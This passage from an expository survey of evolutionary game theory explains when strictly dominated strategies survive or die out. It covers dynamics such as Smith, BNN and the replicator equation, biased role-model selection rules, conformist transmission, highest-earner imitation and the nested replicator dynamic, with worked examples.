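The reply is less convincing for games with few strategies. With four strategies there are only six pairs to compare, and a feeble twin is an easy case because it trails the better strategy by the same amount at every state. Agents in these models remember nothing between revisions, but an agent who remembered a few comparisons between Scissors and Twin would soon see the pattern. With 100 strategies there are 4,950 pairs, and the gap between a dominated strategy and the better one may vary so much that past comparisons are of little use for predicting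 it. The results therefore apply best where there are many options, or where agents see too little of their payoffs to form a general judgement.

### Is the hypnodisk game too artificial?

The payoffs of the hypnodisk game are not linear in the shares, so the game cannot come from random matching in pairs, the setting that early evolutionary game theory mostly studied. Hofbauer and Sandholm defend nonlinear payoffs by pointing to applications such as the standard model of road traffic, in which the delay on each road rises ever more steeply with the number of drivers. The nonlinear game is also convenient because it works for all the dynamics at once. If the dynamic is known in advance, it should usually be possible to find a linear game that makes it cycle, and their earlier theorem for protocols like Smith's and BNN uses linear payoffs.

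They also describe a linear game, due to Hofbauer and Swinkels (1996), that might do the same. It has four strategies arranged in a circle. An agent loses 1 against the opposite strategy, gains a small amount ε against the strategy just before their own, and gets 0 otherwise. If everyone plays strategy 1, strategy 2 earns ε and the others earn less, so the population moves to 2, then to 3, 4 and back to 1. For small ε, most paths end up near this circuit under any dynamic that satisfies positive correlation, although the only Nash equilibrium has equal shares of all four strategies.

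Hofbauer and Sandholm expect that a feeble twin would survive in this game too, but they have not proved it. The twin would be a fifth strategy, and paths in the resulting four-dimensional space are very hard to analyse. In the hypnodisk game with a twin, the space has only three dimensions, and the part without the twin is two-dimensional, so the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem can be used there.

They also suggest that whenever a dynamic covered by the theorem fails to converge in some game, adding strategies to that game can produce dominated strategies that survive. Results by Hofbauer and Swinkels and by Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) show that no reasonable dynamic converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, so every such dynamic has games that could be extended in this way. The theorem establishes that games with surviving dominated strategies exist, but not how common they are. In potential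 games, every dynamic that satisfies positive correlation and Nash stationarity leads to Nash equilibria, so dominated strategies die out.

### Which conditions are necessary?

The table shows which conditions each dynamic satisfies. The projection dynamic, described below, comes from Nagurney and Zhang's work on traffic networks.

| Dynamic | Continuity | Positive correlation | Nash stationarity | Innovation | Strictly dominated strategies |
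|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Yes | Yes | No | No | Always die out |
| Best response | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always die out |
| Smith, BNN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can survive |
| Replicator–Smith mixture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can survive |
| Projection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can survive |
| Logit | Yes | No | No | Yes | Can survive |

Hofbauer and Sandholm conclude that their survival result requires continuity, because the best response dynamic satisfies the other three conditions and eliminates dominated strategies in every game. Not all discontinuous dynamics eliminate them, however. Under the projection dynamic, while all strategies are in use, each strategy's share changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus the simple average of all payoffs, so a dominated strategy keeps losing share relative to the one that dominates it. But shares can reach zero in finite time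 and later rise again, and if both strategies drop to zero, the better one loses its lead.

*Riemannian game dynamics* (2016) discusses a four-strategy game by Sandholm, Dokumacı and Lahkar (2008) in which a dominated strategy keeps returning in this way. It also proves that dominated strategies always die out under a large family of continuous dynamics that includes the replicator equation. Under these dynamics, unused strategies stay unused and no strategy vanishes in finite time. The paper conjectures that dominated strategies can survive under every dynamic in the corresponding discontinuous family, which includes the projection dynamic.

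Dominated strategies can die out even under noisy choice if agents remember past payoffs. Suppose agents apply the logit formula to each strategy's total payoff so far instead of its current payoff. After time t, a feeble twin's total is d·t below the better strategy's, so the ratio of its share to the better strategy's is e^(−dt/η), which tends to zero. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves that, under a whole class of rules based on accumulated payoffs, only strategies that survive repeated elimination of dominated ones remain. The four conditions do not cover these rules because they describe agents who respond to current payoffs and shares, not to accumulated totals.

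Hofbauer and Sandholm use innovation only to keep the twin's share away from zero, and they suspect that a much weaker condition would suffice. Positive correlation and Nash stationarity matter more to their method. Any proof that uses one game for all dynamics must restrict the directions in which the population can move, or some dynamic would settle down in that game. A proof that used a different game for each dynamic might need only continuity and Nash stationarity. For every such dynamic, one would have to construct a game with twins in which the population stays away from equilibrium while using both twins. Hofbauer and Sandholm leave this as an open problem.

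Mertikopoulos and Viossat later showed that innovation is not necessary. They replace positive correlation and Nash stationarity with a single condition:

Σ_i V_i(x) F_i(x) > 0 unless all strategies in use earn the same

Imitators can satisfy this condition, since it allows the population to rest at universal cooperation. The replicator equation satisfies it and is continuous, so these two conditions alone are not enough for survival. Mertikopoulos and Viossat find the missing condition by examining what innovation implies when the dynamics are continuous. Under innovation, an unused best strategy gains players from a share of zero, so its per-capita growth rate is infinite. By continuity, a rare strategy that is only nearly the best must also have a very high per-capita growth rate, possibly higher than that of a better but more common strategy. Innovation is one way to give rare strategies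 this advantage. Their proof assumes the advantage directly, so it does not require agents to discover unused strategies.

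## Can a dominated strategy survive when agents only imitate one another?

A dominated strategy can survive if agents choose their role models unfairly. Mertikopoulos and Viossat keep adoption monotone, which would eliminate strictly dominated strategies under fair selection, and change only the selection multipliers λ_ij. These are positive and may vary with the population state. The agents still only imitate, because they never consider a strategy that nobody plays.

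### Four ways to choose a role model

Mertikopoulos and Viossat propose four rules for agents who may meet several people before choosing a role model.

Under the list rule, an agent meets m random people, lists the strategies they play, and picks one from the list with equal probabilities. An agent who meets one player of strategy 1, two of strategy 2 and two of strategy 3 considers each strategy with probability 1/3. Fair selection among the same five people would give probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. The agent then learns the chosen strategy's payoff, perhaps by talking to the person who plays it, and decides whether to switch.

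Under the majority rule, the agent considers whichever strategy is most common among the m people, and breaks ties at random.

Under the keep-looking rule, an agent who meets someone with the same strategy tries again, up to m times in all, and gives up if all m people play it. Agents already know roughly how well their own strategy does, so they learn little from someone else who plays it.

The fourth rule describes confirmation bias. The agent meets m people and keeps its current strategy if any of them shares it. Otherwise, it considers the strategy of one of them, chosen at random.

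Suppose a rare strategy has a share of 0.1, a common one has a share of 0.9, and m is 3. All three sampled people play the rare strategy with probability 0.001 and the common one with probability 0.729. Otherwise, with probability 0.27, the sample contains both strategies. Under the list rule, the agent then picks the rare one half the time, so the agent considers it with a total probability of 0.001 + 0.27/2 = 0.136. Under the majority rule, the agent considers the rare strategy only if at least two of the three people play it, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

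Under the keep-looking rule, players of the common strategy have three chances to meet someone different, so they consider the rare strategy with probability 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271. Under the confirmation rule, they consider it only if all three people they meet play it, which happens with probability 0.001.

| Rule (m = 3) | Common-strategy player considers the rare strategy | Multiplier | Rare-strategy player considers the common strategy | Multiplier | Favours |
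|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair selection | 0.100 | 1 | 0.900 | 1 | Neither |
| List | 0.136 | 1.36 | 0.864 | 0.96 | Rare strategies |
| Majority | 0.028 | 0.28 | 0.972 | 1.08 | Frequent strategies |
| Keep looking | 0.271 | 2.71 | 0.999 | 1.11 | Rare strategies |
| Confirmation | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.729 | 0.81 | Frequent strategies |

A rule favours the rare strategy if the first multiplier in its row is larger than the second. Under such a rule, the rare strategy would gain players if the two strategies were twins and agents adopted both at the same rate.

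The list and majority rules affect how many players a strategy attracts, because the multiplier depends on the candidate. The other two rules affect how many players a strategy loses, because the multiplier depends on the agent's current strategy. With the keep-looking rule, for example, a rare strategy has an advantage because its players seldom meet one another and so rarely get a second chance to switch. It is no more attractive to outsiders than a common strategy of the same quality.

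The list and majority rules are fair if the agent meets m = 1 or 2 people, since picking one of two people's strategies at random amounts to meeting one person. From m = 3 onwards, the list rule always favours rare strategies and the majority rule always favours frequent ones, whatever the number of strategies. The other two rules are already biased at m = 2. The number of people met may also vary randomly, and an agent who only occasionally makes a list and otherwise selects fairly still favours rare strategies.

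### From the replicator equation to the Smith dynamic

Suppose agents use the list rule and then switch at a rate equal to the payoff gain, if there is one. With m = 1 this is pairwise proportional imitation, and the mean dynamic is the replicator equation, which always eliminates dominated strategies. As m grows, the list comes to include every strategy in use, and the agent picks each with probability 1/n, as in the selection step of the Smith dynamic. The adoption rule is the same, but the resulting dynamic no longer always eliminates dominated strategies.

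When the two strategies have shares of 0.1 and 0.9, the chance of considering the rare one is 0.1 when m is 1, 0.136 when m is 3, 0.33 when m is 10 and 0.48 when m is 30. The chance approaches 0.5 as m grows.

Rarity helps a strategy much less with a small sample than under the Smith dynamic. If a strategy is very rare, the chance that at least one of m sampled people plays it is about m times its share. The list then also includes at least one other strategy, so the rare strategy's multiplier is at most about m/2, or 1.5 when m = 3. Under the Smith dynamic, the multiplier has no such ceiling.

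Mertikopoulos and Viossat expect that when m is small, dominated strategies survive only at smaller payoff disadvantages, and with smaller shares, than under the Smith dynamic. Their preliminary simulations are consistent with this, but they leave a systematic study to others. The two dynamics also differ when some strategy is unused, because agents who follow the list rule can never find it, however many people they meet.

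### Copying success without comparing payoffs

Under imitation of success, an agent adopts a candidate strategy at a rate that depends on that strategy's payoff but not on the payoff of the agent's current strategy. If agents select candidates unfairly, a dominated strategy can then survive even in a game with two strategies and constant payoffs.

Suppose strategy 1 always earns u_1 and strategy 2 always earns u_2, which is smaller but positive. Agents use the keep-looking rule and adopt the candidate at a rate equal to its payoff. Let λ(x) = 1 + x + ... + x^(m−1), the multiplier for an agent whose current strategy has share x. The flows between the strategies are

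from 1 to 2: x_1 x_2 λ(x_1) u_2

from 2 to 1: x_1 x_2 λ(x_2) u_1

Strategy 2 gains players whenever λ(x_1) u_2 is larger than λ(x_2) u_1. When it is very rare, x_1 is close to 1 and x_2 close to 0, so λ(x_1) is close to m and λ(x_2) close to 1. A rare strategy 2 therefore spreads if

u_2 > u_1/m

and it then survives from every starting point at which both strategies have players. With m = 2 it only has to earn more than half as much as the better strategy, and with m = 3 more than a third.

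The shares settle where the two flows are equal, which requires u_2/u_1 = λ(x_2)/λ(x_1). For m = 2 the right-hand side is (1 + x_2)/(2 − x_2), so x_2 = (2q − 1)/(q + 1), where q is the payoff ratio u_2/u_1. The table shows the long-run share of the dominated strategy for several values of q and m. In the last column agents keep looking until they find someone who plays a different strategy, and the share is q/(1 + q).

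| Payoff ratio u_2/u_1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | No limit on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 19% | 33% |
| 0.67 | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 45% | 47% |

Under fair selection every entry would be zero.

These rest points are not Nash equilibria. Suppose the payoffs are 3 and 2 and m is 2, so that 20 per cent of the population settles on strategy 2. Each of these agents would earn 3 instead of 2 by switching. Many of them do switch, but players of strategy 1 look more persistently for someone different and often copy the other strategy when they find it. Agents switch in each direction at a rate of 0.576, so the shares stay constant.

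The dynamic also violates positive correlation. If strategy 2 starts at 1 per cent, its share grows even though it earns less, and the population's average payoff falls from 2.99 to 2.8.

The constant K in imitation of success has no effect under the replicator equation, but it matters here. Agents adopt strategy j at the rate K + F_j, so the relevant ratio is (K + u_2)/(K + u_1). With payoffs of 1 and 0.1 and m = 2, strategy 2 dies out if K is 0, but keeps about 6 per cent of the population if K is 1 and 31 per cent if K is 3. When K is larger, more of the copying is unrelated to payoffs, so the selection step has more influence on the outcome.

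Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove a general result for any protocol whose adoption rates are always positive and are the same in both directions between strategies with equal payoffs, such as imitation driven by dissatisfaction. They consider two strategies that earn 1 and 1 − ε. If selection favours rare strategies, the dominated strategy's share ends up as close to one half as desired for small enough ε. If selection favours frequent strategies, a dominated strategy that starts with slightly more than half of the population takes over completely.

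The bias only has to hold at one state. Suppose that at a state with equal payoffs, players of strategy 1 consider strategy 2 with a larger multiplier than players of strategy 2 consider strategy 1. If strategy 2 starts above its share at that state, then for small enough ε it never falls below that share.

The proof starts with two identical ("twin") strategies that both earn 1, so only the multipliers determine the direction of change. A rule that favours rare strategies then pulls the shares towards one half. Lowering one strategy's payoff slightly makes it dominated, but at every state some distance from one half, the pull is too strong for this small change to reverse. The shares therefore still end up near one half, and the dominated strategy survives.

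### When frequent strategies have the advantage

The majority rule can protect a strategy with a much larger disadvantage, provided that most people already play it. With two strategies and m = 3, the multiplier of a strategy with share x is x(3 − 2x). Under imitation of success with K = 0, strategy 2 gains players whenever x_2(3 − 2x_2) u_2 exceeds x_1(3 − 2x_1) u_1. If strategy 2 earns 90 per cent as much as its rival, it takes over when its starting share is above 55 per cent. This threshold rises to 69 per cent if it earns two thirds as much, and to 97 per cent if it earns one tenth as much. However little strategy 2 earns, it can take over from a high enough starting share, because a strategy that almost nobody plays is almost never the majority in a sample.

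This makes the population slow to respond when payoffs change, as Mertikopoulos and Viossat point out. Suppose 95 per cent of agents play strategy 2. Strategy 1 starts to gain players only when it earns 7.2 times as much. Once strategy 1 has 95 per cent of the population, it keeps its position until strategy 2 earns 7.2 times as much. Adding the payoffs of a coordination game, in which agents earn more by doing what others do, has a similar effect.

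A preference for common strategies can be reasonable. Agents have less information about the payoff of a rare strategy, so their estimate of it is less reliable, and a risk-averse agent may avoid the strategy unless it appears to be much better. The same caution could affect agents who choose from a complete list of strategies, so common strategies could also have an advantage under innovative dynamics.

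### Switching only to better strategies

Mertikopoulos and Viossat regard protocols without payoff comparison as debatable, because agents who follow them often switch to strategies that earn less than their own. Their main theorem therefore also covers agents who compare payoffs. With only two strategies, these agents never switch from the better one to the worse one, so the dominated strategy dies out. A dominated strategy can survive only if other strategies sometimes earn less than it does and the shares of the population using each strategy keep changing.

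The theorem has four conditions.

The first is the version of positive correlation described earlier, under which the sum of V_i F_i is positive unless all strategies in use earn the same. It holds with any positive multipliers if agents switch only to strategies that earn more than their own, because every switch then raises the agent's payoff. It also holds if agents adopt only strategies that earn more than average and the multiplier depends only on the candidate, or if they leave only strategies that earn less than average and the multiplier depends only on the current strategy.

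The second condition is continuity. The third is that whenever all strategies are in use and the population is not at a Nash equilibrium, each strategy is losing players to others, gaining players from others, or both.

The fourth condition is a bias toward either rarity or frequency. Under an advantage to rarity, the rarer of two twins never has a lower per-capita growth rate than the more common one, and it has a strictly higher rate when players are leaving the twins, when players are joining them, or both. An advantage to frequency reverses the roles. Each of the four selection rules satisfies one version or the other if the adoption step treats twins alike.

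By the theorem, for any protocol meeting these conditions, there are four-strategy games in which strategy 4 persists even though strategy 3 strictly dominates it. The share of strategy 4 eventually stays above 1/2 − η if rare strategies have the advantage, and above 1 − η if frequent ones do. The number η can be as small as desired, but the game depends on it.

When rare strategies have an advantage, this holds from almost every starting point. The exceptions are states close to a line of equilibria and states where some strategy has nearly no players. When common strategies have an advantage, strategy 4 must also start with at least as many players as strategy 3.

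The proof uses the hypnodisk game, in which the population circles endlessly in a ring, and adds a twin of strategy 3. Selection that favours rare strategies pushes the twins' shares towards equality.

The ratio can keep moving closer to one even though the advantage is strict only some of the time. Under the keep-looking rule, for example, the advantage is strict only while agents are leaving the twins. When nobody is leaving them, the third condition implies that other agents are joining them, so their combined share is growing. That share cannot grow forever while the population stays in the ring, so agents eventually leave the twins again and the ratio moves closer to one.

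As in the earlier constructions, strategy 4 therefore keeps about one sixth of the population if the ring is narrow, even with a small penalty. Mertikopoulos and Viossat bring this share close to one half by moving the centre of the ring to a state where strategy 3 and its twin together make up almost the whole population.

If frequent strategies have the advantage, the ratio moves away from one instead. A twin that starts ahead of strategy 3 eventually takes their entire combined share. A small penalty on the twin does not bring strategy 3 back, because the selection bias against a rare strategy outweighs the extra payoff. Moving the centre of the ring then raises the dominated strategy's share to nearly the whole population.

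As with Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem, the guarantee covers only small penalties in a specially built game. But here agents never discover unused strategies, and if they follow a pairwise comparison rule, they never switch to a strategy with a lower current payoff. The only change that lets the dominated strategy survive is in whom agents consider imitating.

The result extends to agents who see payoffs before choosing a candidate strategy. An agent might meet several people, learn what all their strategies earn, and adopt each one with a probability that rises with its payoff. Choosing a candidate and deciding whether to adopt it are then not neatly separate steps, but among strategies with equal payoffs, the rarer one still grows faster per capita. Versions of the theorem therefore apply as long as the switch rates vary smoothly.

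### Simulations with larger penalties

Mertikopoulos and Viossat test payoff comparison in a game with linear payoffs, the bad Rock-Paper-Scissors game that Hofbauer and Sandholm used for the BNN and Smith dynamics. The payoffs are again 1, −2 and 0, with a penalty d on Twin. Agents follow the keep-looking rule with m = 4 and switch at a rate equal to the payoff gain. They simulate d = 0.04 and d = 0.08 from two starting points each. Twin survives in all four runs, and for each penalty both paths appear to approach the same cycle.

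Suppose 50 per cent of the population plays Rock, 20 Paper, 20 Scissors and 10 Twin, and that Twin has no penalty at first. Rock and Paper both earn −0.1, while Scissors and Twin both earn −0.8, so players leave Scissors and Twin. A Scissors player has a multiplier of 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 ≈ 1.25, and a Twin player has one of 1.11. Scissors therefore loses players at a per-capita rate of 0.61 and Twin at 0.54, so Twin's per-capita growth rate is 0.07 higher.

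At this state, a penalty of 0.04 lowers Twin's growth relative to Scissors by about 0.04, so Twin still gains on Scissors. A penalty of 0.08 lowers it by 0.09, so Twin falls behind. But Twin's advantage grows as it becomes rarer. If the 30 per cent on Scissors and Twin split into 27 per cent on Scissors and 3 per cent on Twin, the advantage without a penalty is 0.16, and Twin gains on Scissors even with d = 0.08. The rule does not favour Twin while players are joining Scissors and Twin, so the largest penalty Twin can withstand is smaller over a whole cycle than at this state alone.

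In another set of simulations, the population's own cycles are replaced by an opponent who alternates between two moves, L and R. Strategy 1 earns 1 against L and 0 against R. Strategy 2 earns 0 against L and 1 against R, and strategy 3 always earns ε less than strategy 2. The opponent ignores what the population does and plays each move for one unit of time, with smooth transitions between them. Agents again use the keep-looking rule with m = 4 and compare payoffs.

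When the opponent plays L, players leave strategies 2 and 3 for strategy 1, and they leave the more common of 2 and 3 at a higher per-capita rate. When the opponent plays R, players return to 2 and 3 nearly in proportion to their shares. Each round trip therefore brings the shares of 2 and 3 closer together, apart from the effect of ε.

The dominated strategy's average share is around 20 per cent with ε = 0.05 and around 10 per cent with ε = 0.1. Under fair selection it would die out in both cases.

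A rule that favours frequent strategies is less reliable in this setting. In most of the simulations with such a rule, either strategy 1 or strategy 3, the dominated strategy, takes over early on. If strategy 3 takes over, strategy 1 disappears, leaving strategy 2 as the only alternative. Because agents compare payoffs, strategy 2 then drives strategy 3 to extinction.

### Conformist transmission

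In the 1980s, well before this work, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied a similar effect in cultural evolution. They modelled conformist transmission, in which learners are disproportionately likely to copy common behaviours. A learner in their model observes a few role models and adopts a behaviour with a probability that can differ from its share in the sample.

Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extend the scheme to any number of behaviours. With three role models, a learner who sees one behaviour twice and another once adopts the more common one with probability 2/3 + D/3. The coefficient D measures conformity. If nobody's payoff matters and everyone copies in this way, a share x_i changes in each generation by

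D x_i (x_i − Σ_k x_k²)

Setting D = 1 gives the majority rule with m = 3. Setting D = −1/2 gives the list rule, because the learner then picks each behaviour half the time. The sum of squares lies between the smallest and largest shares, so the most common behaviour grows and the rarest shrinks when D is positive, and the reverse happens when D is negative.

Denton and colleagues prove that the population converges to equal shares of all behaviours if D is negative. If D is positive and one behaviour starts as the most common, it takes over. These results apply to twins because the behaviours earn the same. When whole generations copy at once, however, a preference for rare behaviours can overshoot if samples are larger, and the shares may cycle or become chaotic instead of settling.

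Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, combine conformity with payoffs. Let p be the share of cooperators in a group where cooperating is individually costly. Each generation it changes by

p(1 − p) [(1 − α) β (b_C − b_D) + α (2p − 1)]

The payoffs of cooperators and defectors are b_C and b_D, β scales the payoff difference to lie between −1 and 1, and α is the strength of conformity. The conformist part, α p(1 − p)(2p − 1), is the formula for three role models with two behaviours and D = α. The equation therefore describes people who copy the majority of three role models with weight α and follow payoffs with weight 1 − α.

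Without punishment, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by the same amount in every state, so it is strictly dominated and the payoff term equals −(1 − α). The conformist term is at most α. Cooperation can therefore last only if α is above one half, and even with α = 0.6, more than 83 per cent of the group must already cooperate. Henrich and Boyd think such strong conformity is very unlikely because it would prevent useful new practices from ever spreading.

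Much weaker conformity is enough to preserve the punishment of defectors. Punishing is also dominated if nobody punishes those who fail to punish, since it always lowers the punisher's payoff. But when nearly everybody cooperates, there is rarely anyone to punish, so the loss is small. Suppose people fail to cooperate by mistake 5 per cent of the time, and that punishing someone lowers the punisher's payoff by half as much as it lowers the payoff of the person punished. A common habit of punishing then survives if α is above 2.5 per cent.

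If punishment lowers a defector's payoff by more than cooperating would, payoffs favour cooperation as well. If one stage of punishment is not enough, people can add further stages in which they punish those who failed to punish, and these reduce the punishers' payoffs even less. Henrich and Boyd conclude that with enough stages, any positive amount of conformity can stabilize cooperation.

Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009), in *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, apply the same kind of equation to a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator gets b, between 1 and 2, and every other payoff is 0. Defection then earns more at every state except the one where nobody cooperates. Cooperation can persist once it is common if

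α > (b − 1)/(2b − 1)

With b = 1.5, this threshold is 0.25. With α = 0.4, cooperation takes over if it starts above two thirds of the population and dies out if it starts below. The required starting share is always more than half, so cooperators who start in the minority die out for any b and α.

When agents play with and imitate only their neighbours on a network, conformity can help or hurt cooperators. In simulations with 10,000 agents, Peña and colleagues found that conformity raised cooperation when the agents formed a ring. It lowered cooperation in scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many neighbours. Without conformity, successful cooperators at the hubs spread their strategy, but with conformity their less connected neighbours can sway them towards defection. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) also finds that conformity generally harms cooperation on scale-free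 networks, where its populations always ended in either full cooperation or full defection.

These conformist models resemble the majority rule, but their agents sometimes follow the majority instead of payoffs, so a defector with a higher payoff than a neighbouring cooperator may still switch to cooperating because it is common. Under the majority rule with payoff comparison, popularity only determines which strategy agents look at, and they still reject a strategy that earns less. Conformity of that kind therefore cannot save cooperation in a two-strategy prisoner's dilemma. The conformist models are closer to imitation of success, under which agents may adopt a strategy without comparing it to their own.

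### Copying the highest earner

In the rules so far, selection depends on how common strategies are, and payoffs matter only at adoption. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*, study agents who use payoffs to select the candidate. One agent at a time switches to the strategy of the highest earner in the population. If all the highest earners play strategy j, a revising agent considers j with probability 1, so the selection multiplier is 1/x_j for j and zero for every other strategy.

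When all agents have the same payoffs, this amounts to choosing the best strategy currently in use. Agents never select a strictly dominated strategy while anybody plays the strategy that dominates it, so its share falls as e^(−t), as under the best response dynamic. Extreme selection by itself therefore does not protect dominated strategies, and a strategy gains from being rare only if it is also the best. The switch rates jump whenever the best strategy changes, so Mertikopoulos and Viossat's theorem does not apply to such rules.

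Aghaeeyan and Ramazi model a population of several types, each with its own payoffs from two strategies, A and B. Each payoff depends on the overall share playing A. The highest earner may then have payoffs quite unlike those of an agent who copies them. Copying is still understandable, because, as *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (2026) points out, agents who cannot reliably judge their own payoffs may use other people's visible success as a guide.

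In a small population, the share playing A can fluctuate forever under this rule. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi simulated six types in populations of 40, 80, 160 and 320 agents, and the long-run fluctuations narrowed as the population grew. They prove that the fluctuations vanish as the population size approaches infinity. The mean dynamic in their model always converges to a rest point, under mild assumptions about where the top earners' payoffs cross.

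They leave open whether this also holds with more than two strategies. It cannot hold in every game, because with identical payoffs the rule reduces to the best response dynamic while all strategies are in use, which cycles forever in bad Rock-Paper-Scissors.

Dominated strategies can survive at these rest points without any cycling. Another of Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's examples has ten types. For five of them, which make up 49 per cent of the population, A gives a lower payoff than B whatever the others do. For another type, with 8 per cent of the population, B is always worse than A.

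In the simulations, 52 per cent of agents play A at the start. The highest earners at that point are A-players of the type that always does better with A, so everyone who revises switches to A. The share playing A rises to 68 per cent, where B-players of another type earn the same payoff, 1.68. Any further rise would make those B-players the highest earners, and agents who revise would copy B instead.

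Because all types copy the same people, the share of A-players tends to 68 per cent within every type, including the five for which A is strictly dominated. The largest of those five earns 0.26 from A and would earn 1.63 from B. About 36 per cent of the population ends up playing a strategy that is strictly dominated for its own type, because agents respond to the payoffs of people for whom the strategy works better.

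## Does every bias in choosing candidates let dominated strategies survive?

No, strictly dominated strategies can die out even when the bias is so strong that strategies with higher payoffs don't always grow faster. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024) prove this in *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning* for agents who mostly compare themselves with users of similar strategies. A bus rider, for example, is more likely to hear about another bus route than about driving.

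### Comparing mostly within a group

Suppose commuters choose between two bus routes, Bus 1 and Bus 2, and a car. The buses form one group and the car forms another. With probability q, a revising commuter meets a random member of their own group, and with probability 1 − q, a random member of the whole population. The commuter then copies that person's strategy at a rate equal to the payoff gain, if there is one. This example has one level of grouping, but Mertikopoulos and Sandholm allow any number, such as public or private transport, then bus or metro, then the route.

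Let x_G be the share of the population in the group G that contains strategy i. An agent playing i considers j with probability

p_ij = (1 − q) x_j + q x_j/x_G if j is in G

p_ij = (1 − q) x_j if it is not

The selection multiplier is 1 − q + q/x_G within a group and 1 − q between groups. If q is 3/4 and 60 per cent of commuters take a bus (x_G = 0.6), the multiplier is 1.5 between the two buses and 0.25 between a bus and the car.

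The multiplier between any two strategies is the same in both directions, so the net flow from j to i is x_i x_j λ_ij (F_i − F_j). Adding up these flows gives the nested replicator equation,

dx_i/dt = x_i [(1 − q)(F_i − F̄) + q (F_i − F̄_G)]

where F̄_G is the average payoff within the group. At q = 0 this is the replicator equation. Imitation of success and imitation driven by dissatisfaction lead to the same equation, because the constant K in their adoption rates cancels when the multipliers are equal in both directions, as they are not under the keep-looking rule.

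### When the better strategy shrinks faster

The table shows a state where q = 3/4, the population's average payoff is 5.6, and the average payoff among bus riders is 8.

| | Share | Payoff | Per-capita growth, replicator | Per-capita growth, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 1 | 0.3 | 6 | +0.4 | −1.4 |
| Bus 2 | 0.3 | 10 | +4.4 | +2.6 |
| Car | 0.4 | 2 | −3.6 | −0.9 |

Bus 1 earns more than the population average, but it loses riders because most of them compare it with Bus 2. It even shrinks faster than the car, which earns 4 less than Bus 1. Drivers who look within their own group meet only other drivers, so they have few chances to switch.

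Suppose the payoffs stay at these values, so that Bus 1 strictly dominates the car. The log-ratio proof for the replicator equation relies on the ratio of drivers to Bus 1 riders falling, but here that ratio rises without limit. This is because, once nearly everyone takes Bus 2, Bus 1 shrinks at a rate of 4 and the car at a rate of only 0.25 × 8 = 2. The car still dies out, but a proof of this can't rely on that ratio.

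### Shares as a function of cumulative payoffs

The replacement comes from a link between the replicator equation and learning. Let y_i be the total payoff that strategy i has offered up to now, and suppose that agents choose strategies by the logit formula

x_i = exp(y_i) / Σ_k exp(y_k)

The log-ratio of two shares is then y_i − y_j, which changes at the rate F_i − F_j. Since the shares also sum to one, they follow the replicator equation. The initial totals determine the starting shares. The population therefore moves exactly as it would under pairwise proportional imitation, even though these agents never meet or copy one another. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm trace this derivation back at least to Rustichini (1999).

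The logit formula has a well-known flaw, which the economist Daniel McFadden illustrated in the 1970s. Suppose the car has a total of −0.5 and the bus −1, so that 1.6 people drive for every bus rider. If the bus company paints half its buses red and half blue, and commuters treat the colours as separate strategies, the ratio drops to 0.8. Ben-Akiva and McFadden developed nested logit to avoid this. In their rule, people choose between groups and then within the chosen group. With S_G standing for the sum of exp(y_k) over the strategies in group G,

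x_G = S_G^(1−q) / Σ_H S_H^(1−q), where the sum runs over all groups H

x_i = x_G exp(y_i) / S_G

The exponent makes the choice between groups less sensitive to payoffs than the choice within a group. With q = 3/4, people respond four times as strongly to payoffs when choosing a colour as when choosing between car and bus, and painting the buses lowers the ratio only from 1.6 to 1.4.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that nested logit applied to cumulative payoffs gives exactly the nested replicator equation. Taking logarithms shows how to recover the totals from the shares. Apart from a term that is the same for all strategies, y_i equals

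ln x_i + (q/(1 − q)) ln x_G

Call this the score of strategy i. The gap between two strategies' scores changes at exactly the rate F_i − F_j, whatever their groups.

If strategy j strictly dominates strategy i, the gap between their scores grows without limit. The score of j is never positive, because shares are at most one, so the score of i must tend to minus infinity. Since x_G is at least as large as x_i, this can happen only if x_i tends to zero.

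### Slower extinction across groups

If the two strategies belong to the same group, the terms in x_G cancel and the usual log-ratio proof works. With a payoff gap of at least ε, the dominated share falls at least as fast as e^(−εt), up to a constant factor. If they belong to different groups, the proof guarantees only a decline at the rate e^(−(1−q)εt). With ε = 0.1 and q = 3/4, the exponential factor falls to 0.7 per cent after 50 units of time within a group, but only after 200 across groups.

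Mertikopoulos and Sandholm illustrate the difference with a congestion game:

F_1 = −5 − 2x_1 − 4x_2 − 6x_3

F_2 = −5 − 3x_1 − 6x_3

F_3 = −2 − x_1 − 4x_2 − 8x_3

Strategies 1 and 2 are Bus 1 and Bus 2, and strategy 3 is the car. Bus 1 is the only dominated strategy, since the car always earns at least 1 more. The two stable outcomes are everyone driving and everyone taking Bus 2.

When nearly everyone drives, both buses earn −11 and the car earns −10. Bus 1 shrinks at a rate of 1 under the replicator equation but only 0.25 with q = 3/4, because its riders mostly compare it with Bus 2, which earns the same. When nearly everyone takes Bus 2, Bus 1 shrinks at a rate of 4 in both cases, because the better alternative, Bus 2, is in its own group.

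The bias can also determine which outcome the population reaches. If 45 per cent of people start on Bus 1, 40 per cent on Bus 2 and 15 per cent driving, everyone ends up driving under the replicator equation. With q = 3/4, everyone ends up on Bus 2 instead, because people leaving Bus 1 mostly meet riders of Bus 2.

### Testing the explanation on twins

This bias does not let dominated strategies survive because, unlike the list and keep-looking rules, it does not pull the shares of twins towards each other. Under those rules, the pull outweighs a small payoff penalty on one twin, so the dominated twin survives.

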